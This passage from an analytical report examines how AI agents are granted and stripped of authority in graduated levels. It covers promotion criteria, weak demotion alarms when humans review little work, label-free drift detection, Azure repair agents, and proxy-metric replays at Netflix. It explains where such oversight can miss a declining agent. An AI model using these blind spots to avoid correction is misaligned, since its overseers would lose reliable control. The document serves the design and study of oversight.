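A person can move a skill from observe-only to L0 after a set number of sessions, without any test of quality. The agent has produced nothing by then, so it has no record to test. This is how the ladder avoids getting stuck on the bottom step, and it is reasonable because a person will review every draft at L0. Later promotions have more conditions:

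- The share of outputs that needed correction is lower than it was three evaluation windows earlier.
- That share is also below a fixed limit.
- If a validated quality scorer exists, enough of the outputs reach its pass mark.
- A person authorises the promotion.

The evidence about quality at L0 and L1 therefore comes from people who check every output, so they are in effect hand-labelling. At half an hour each, the institute's 200 weekly summaries would take 100 hours to check, more than its two specialists have. The ladder makes the labels more useful, since each correction also improves a summary that someone needs. But the ladder still depends on those labels, and the optional scorer must already have been validated.

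The requirement to improve is also a less useful test than the fixed limit. An agent that needed no corrections three windows ago can't improve on zero, so the rule would hold it back. An agent that never improves can still pass by luck. If it needs corrections on 4% of its outputs and each window has 50 outputs, it will meet the requirement about 40% of the time.

Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully. They recommend occasionally testing the reviewer with planted errors. The institute could reverse a finding in a few drafts and count how many of these reversals the specialists catch.

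Nobody has yet shown that the ladder works. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition. A language model scored the outputs for qualities such as grounding and actionability. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned the professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 on unfamiliar topics and returned to 0.957 when the system changed how it generated answers. The same model also helped choose the outputs it scored, and the pilot never promoted or demoted a skill.

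### Demotion when nobody is checking

The system demotes a skill automatically if the correction rate passes a second limit or the work becomes too unfamiliar. The skill can regain its level only by meeting the promotion conditions again and receiving a new authorisation. This asymmetry makes sense because a needless demotion adds some review time, while a missed decline lets bad work through.

The correction rate is a poor alarm at L2, however, because people no longer check most of the work. Suppose the agent's summaries get worse until 20% are unsound, and a specialist reads one in 20. She corrects about 1% of all summaries, so the agent looks excellent. The institute should count corrections only among the summaries she reads, and should pick those summaries at random. Even then, she reads ten a week, so an alarm set to go off above 10% would miss the decline in more than a third of weeks.

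Some methods try to detect a decline without labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) looks for changes in the data that increase a model's errors, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to look for them. The 2025 paper's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data changes, and Afrin and Shihab's example showed that some such assumption is unavoidable.

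*Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, instead keeps a set of tasks with known answers. It defines five levels of authority, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended, and demotes an agent when a measure passes its limit in replayed tests or in production. Replaying old tasks would show whether a new model had made the agent worse, but not whether the kind of work the agent is given had changed.

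A good record at one level may also be weak evidence about the next. At L2, the agent may build several steps on a mistake that a person at L1 would have caught before anything depended on it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires the evidence for a promotion to apply to the state the agent would enter. The framework allows demotion to be faster than promotion, and cool-down periods can stop an agent from bouncing between levels.

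### Automatic demotion in a live network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft Azure already grants authority in steps to agents that repair faults in a cloud network. The agents begin by advising engineers and can eventually act alone on approved kinds of fault. Promotion depends on measures such as their success rate, needless repairs and how often engineers overrule them. If failures on one kind of fault pass a threshold, the agents lose authority for that kind. If failures rise everywhere, the whole system can go back to giving advice.

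Malik, a Microsoft employee, reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults and act needlessly in under 5% of cases, with no effect that customers could see. Without case counts or results for each level, these figures don't show how much the ladder contributed.

The setting suits the method unusually well. After each repair, an agent runs health checks and watches for a relapse, which quickly shows whether the repair worked without relying on anyone's opinion. The system also saves each device's configuration before changing it and limits how many devices an action can affect. The institute has no comparable check for summaries.

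Safeguards like these can also make a system perform worse. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a system that puts every retrained model through a two-stage limited trial and restores the old model if the new one does worse. They expected the system never to do meaningfully worse than simpler policies on 13 data streams, but it sometimes did. When retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the trial and the rollback improved the overall result on 11 of the streams. On a stream with corrupted data, designed to show the value of rollback, the system did roll back, but policies that simply retrained still did better.

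This is probably because a trial delays the switch to a better model, and delays it longer when labels arrive late. The system did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams it beat three simpler policies at once, though only within a limited range of costs. Sadeghian and colleagues also counted every wrong prediction equally. A team that fears one disastrous mistake more than many small ones would have a stronger reason to keep the trial.

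### A weight that falls with each error

Authority can also change continuously. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a bandit, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. The bandit shows a user one of five news articles and sees whether the user clicks. A language model predicts the chance of a click for all five. The bandit then treats the predictions for the four articles it didn't show as extra data, but gives each a fraction w of the weight of a real result.

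If one kind of article was clicked once in four showings, its estimated click rate is 0.25. In a simple average, adding a prediction of 0.8 with a weight of 0.25 raises the estimate to (1 + 0.25 × 0.8) ÷ (4 + 0.25) = 0.28.

The weight depends on how wrong the model has been about the articles the bandit did show:

new running error = 0.95 × old running error + 0.05 × (prediction − result)²

w = 0.3 × e^(−10 × running error)

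The result is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The running error starts at zero, so w starts at 0.30. Three invented rounds might go like this:

| Round | Prediction for the article shown | Result | Squared error | Running error | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.022 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.053 | 0.18 |

The model's average squared error is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. Yet it keeps more than half of its initial weight, because the running error started at zero and moves slowly. The formula therefore gives the model the most weight before any record has justified it. Starting the running error at 0.25 would fix this, since w would begin at about 0.02 and rise only if the model predicted well.

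Pershin and colleagues measured regret, which here is the number of clicks the bandit missed by showing the wrong article. Over 100 rounds, the results were:

| Version | Regret |
|---|---|
| No language model | 32 |
| Predictions with a constant weight of 0.1 | 26 |
| Predictions with the error-based weight | 33 |
| Constant weight of 0.1, with a vaguer prompt | 35 |

The paper's 19% improvement came from the constant weight. The version that tied the weight to the model's record did slightly worse than using no model. On a second task, deciding whether to eat mushrooms, both versions tested with a language model increased regret, and neither used the error-based weight.

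Pershin and colleagues think that their formula was too strict and cut the weight below 0.02. But the running error they report, 0.05 to 0.08, would give a weight of 0.13 to 0.18, which is higher than the constant 0.1 that worked better. The reason for the poor result is therefore unclear, and it may just be chance. They ran each version once, and the gap between the best version and the bandit without a language model is six clicks. Only about 38 rounds included an article that the user would click, so picking at random would miss about 30 clicks. The bandit without a language model had apparently not learned anything useful yet.

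The idea is still sensible, because the model has to predict each result before seeing it and the bandit collects results by acting. Its weakness is that errors on options the bandit tried determine the weight given to predictions about options it didn't try. A model that is accurate on familiar articles but wrong about unusual ones would keep its influence until the bandit had shown enough of the unusual ones.

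### Replaying 200 experiments at Netflix

A company that has already run many experiments can use them to test a new metric. Netflix tests changes by randomly assigning members to the old version or a new one. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked whether 14 days of data would have led to the same decisions as 63 days. They used 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 new versions with the old ones.

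Their metric was a surrogate index, a prediction of a long-term outcome from short-term ones. A simple linear model predicted each member's daily average over 63 days from the first 14 daily values of the same measure. They then compared the statistical conclusions from the two periods:

- The conclusions matched for about 95% of the new versions.
- Of the versions that the index would have launched, 79% were also significantly better at 63 days.
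- Of the versions that were significantly better at 63 days, the index found 65%.
- The index would never have launched a version that was significantly worse at 63 days.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks. About 79% of the versions had no significant effect at 63 days, so a metric that always reported "no effect" would have matched on 79%. The 95% also seems slightly too high, because the index found no effect for about 86.5% of versions, which means the two conclusions must differ on at least 7.5%. Some agreement is also built in, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

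The other figures are still decent evidence for the index. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to find as many good changes, but could run up to four times as many if each test lasted two weeks. The comparison assumes that extra tests cost little and that the extra ideas are as good as the old ones.

Netflix could do this replay because each test had tried both versions on real people, which the institute has never done with its drafts.

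### Why good scores can lead to bad decisions

Zhang and colleagues checked decisions, which is a different test from checking scores. In this invented example, a company launches every change that a metric scores above zero:

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Average error | True gain from launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | | 4 |
| Metric A, which doubles every effect | 6 | 2 | −2 | −6 | 2 | 4 |
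| Metric B, which adds 1.5 to every effect | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Both metrics correlate perfectly with the truth, and B's scores are closer to it on average. But using B results in launching a harmful change, while using A doesn't. This decision depends on whether each change's score has the correct sign, which matters more for changes with large effects.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on audits of medical records, with a rule that sends some of each agent's answers to a clinician. Two agents were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, the more accurate one needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases and the other only 29.6%. The researchers chose each rule on one set of cases and tested it on another. They note that saved records of an agent's work are enough to test a rule that accepts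 or escalates finished work, but not one under which a person's intervention changes what the agent does next.

Replays can also flatter a metric. Members who watch more are more likely to stay subscribed. If one test group happens to contain more keen viewers, both viewing and retention will look better there, and viewing will seem to have identified a good change. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid this by choosing the winning version with some of the members and measuring its benefit on the others. The expected benefit of launching changes by a metric is then proportional to

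covariance of the true effects on metric and outcome ÷ standard deviation of the measured effects on the metric

Clickbait scores poorly by this standard because it raises clicks without making people stay. Chou and colleagues replayed 123 Netflix tests and estimated that a new decision rule would have raised the total benefit by 33%. The evidence was only suggestive (p-values of 0.07 to 0.09), but the rule was easy to adopt, and Netflix adopted it.

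### A change that works by another route

A surrogate index is reliable only if the change affects the long-term outcome entirely through the short-term measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) states this as an assumption, which is much the same as Prentice's criterion in medicine.

Suppose that in past tests of recommendations, each extra hour of viewing in the first fortnight went with 0.6 extra hours later. Netflix then tests a feature that starts the next episode automatically. It adds an hour in the first fortnight, so the index predicts a gain of 0.6 hours later. But the feature gradually annoys people, which reduces later viewing by 0.8 hours, so the true effect is a loss of 0.2. Replaying the 200 old tests wouldn't have revealed the problem, because none of them included a feature that annoyed people like this.

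A team therefore needs what *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) calls a principled reason to link a change's effect on the metric to its effect on the long-term outcome. Chou and colleagues chose their 123 tests because those tests resembled the ones the new rule would decide. On a novel task, a team may have no similar tests.

Larger experiments don't make it safer to rely on a proxy metric alone. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) simulated changes that had no effect on the true outcome. When launch decisions used only the proxy, larger samples led to more of these useless changes being launched, because the test became better at detecting small effects on the proxy. Chou recommends giving the true outcome more weight as the sample grows. In a set of Netflix tests that used clicks as a proxy for plays, the best mix gave plays 48% of the weight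 with 5 million members in each group and about 90% with 25 million.

### What a limited trial would take

The institute could let its judge choose the draft for a random tenth of papers and send the first draft for the rest. Lonkar's gate likewise ends with a small live trial. Such a trial makes sense if people can tell how a summary turned out soon enough to act on it, and if a bad choice does little irreversible harm.

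A delay increases the harm:

summaries affected before the first results = summaries a week × share steered × weeks of delay

With 200 summaries a week, a tenth of them steered and a four-week delay, the judge would steer 80 summaries before the institute had any warning. If its choices doubled the share of unsound summaries from 10% to 20%, the institute would send out about eight extra bad ones, which it could correct. With a delay of a year, the number would rise to about 100, and staff might already have based decisions on them.

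Small effects also take a long time to detect. Chou gives a standard formula for the number of cases in each of two equal groups:

n = 2 × (z + 0.84)² × variance of the outcome ÷ effect²

The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose 10% of summaries are unsound, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the judge's choices would lower this to 8%:

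n = 2 × 2.485² × 0.09 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,800

Detecting a two-point improvement would take about 5,600 summaries across the two groups, or 28 weeks of the agent's output. Detecting a one-point improvement would take four times as long, over two years. Steering only a tenth of the summaries is safer than steering half, but detecting the two-point improvement would then take about 77 weeks.

Someone also has to find out which of those summaries were unsound. Netflix records viewing automatically, but the institute can't rely on readers to report unsound summaries, because a misled reader may never notice. The specialists would have to grade the summaries, and they could grade both the judge's choice and the first draft before either reaches a reader. A live trial would then add risk, and the institute would learn little more about soundness from it. It would be more useful for questions that can only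 be answered by observing readers, such as whether better summaries lead them to open the right papers.
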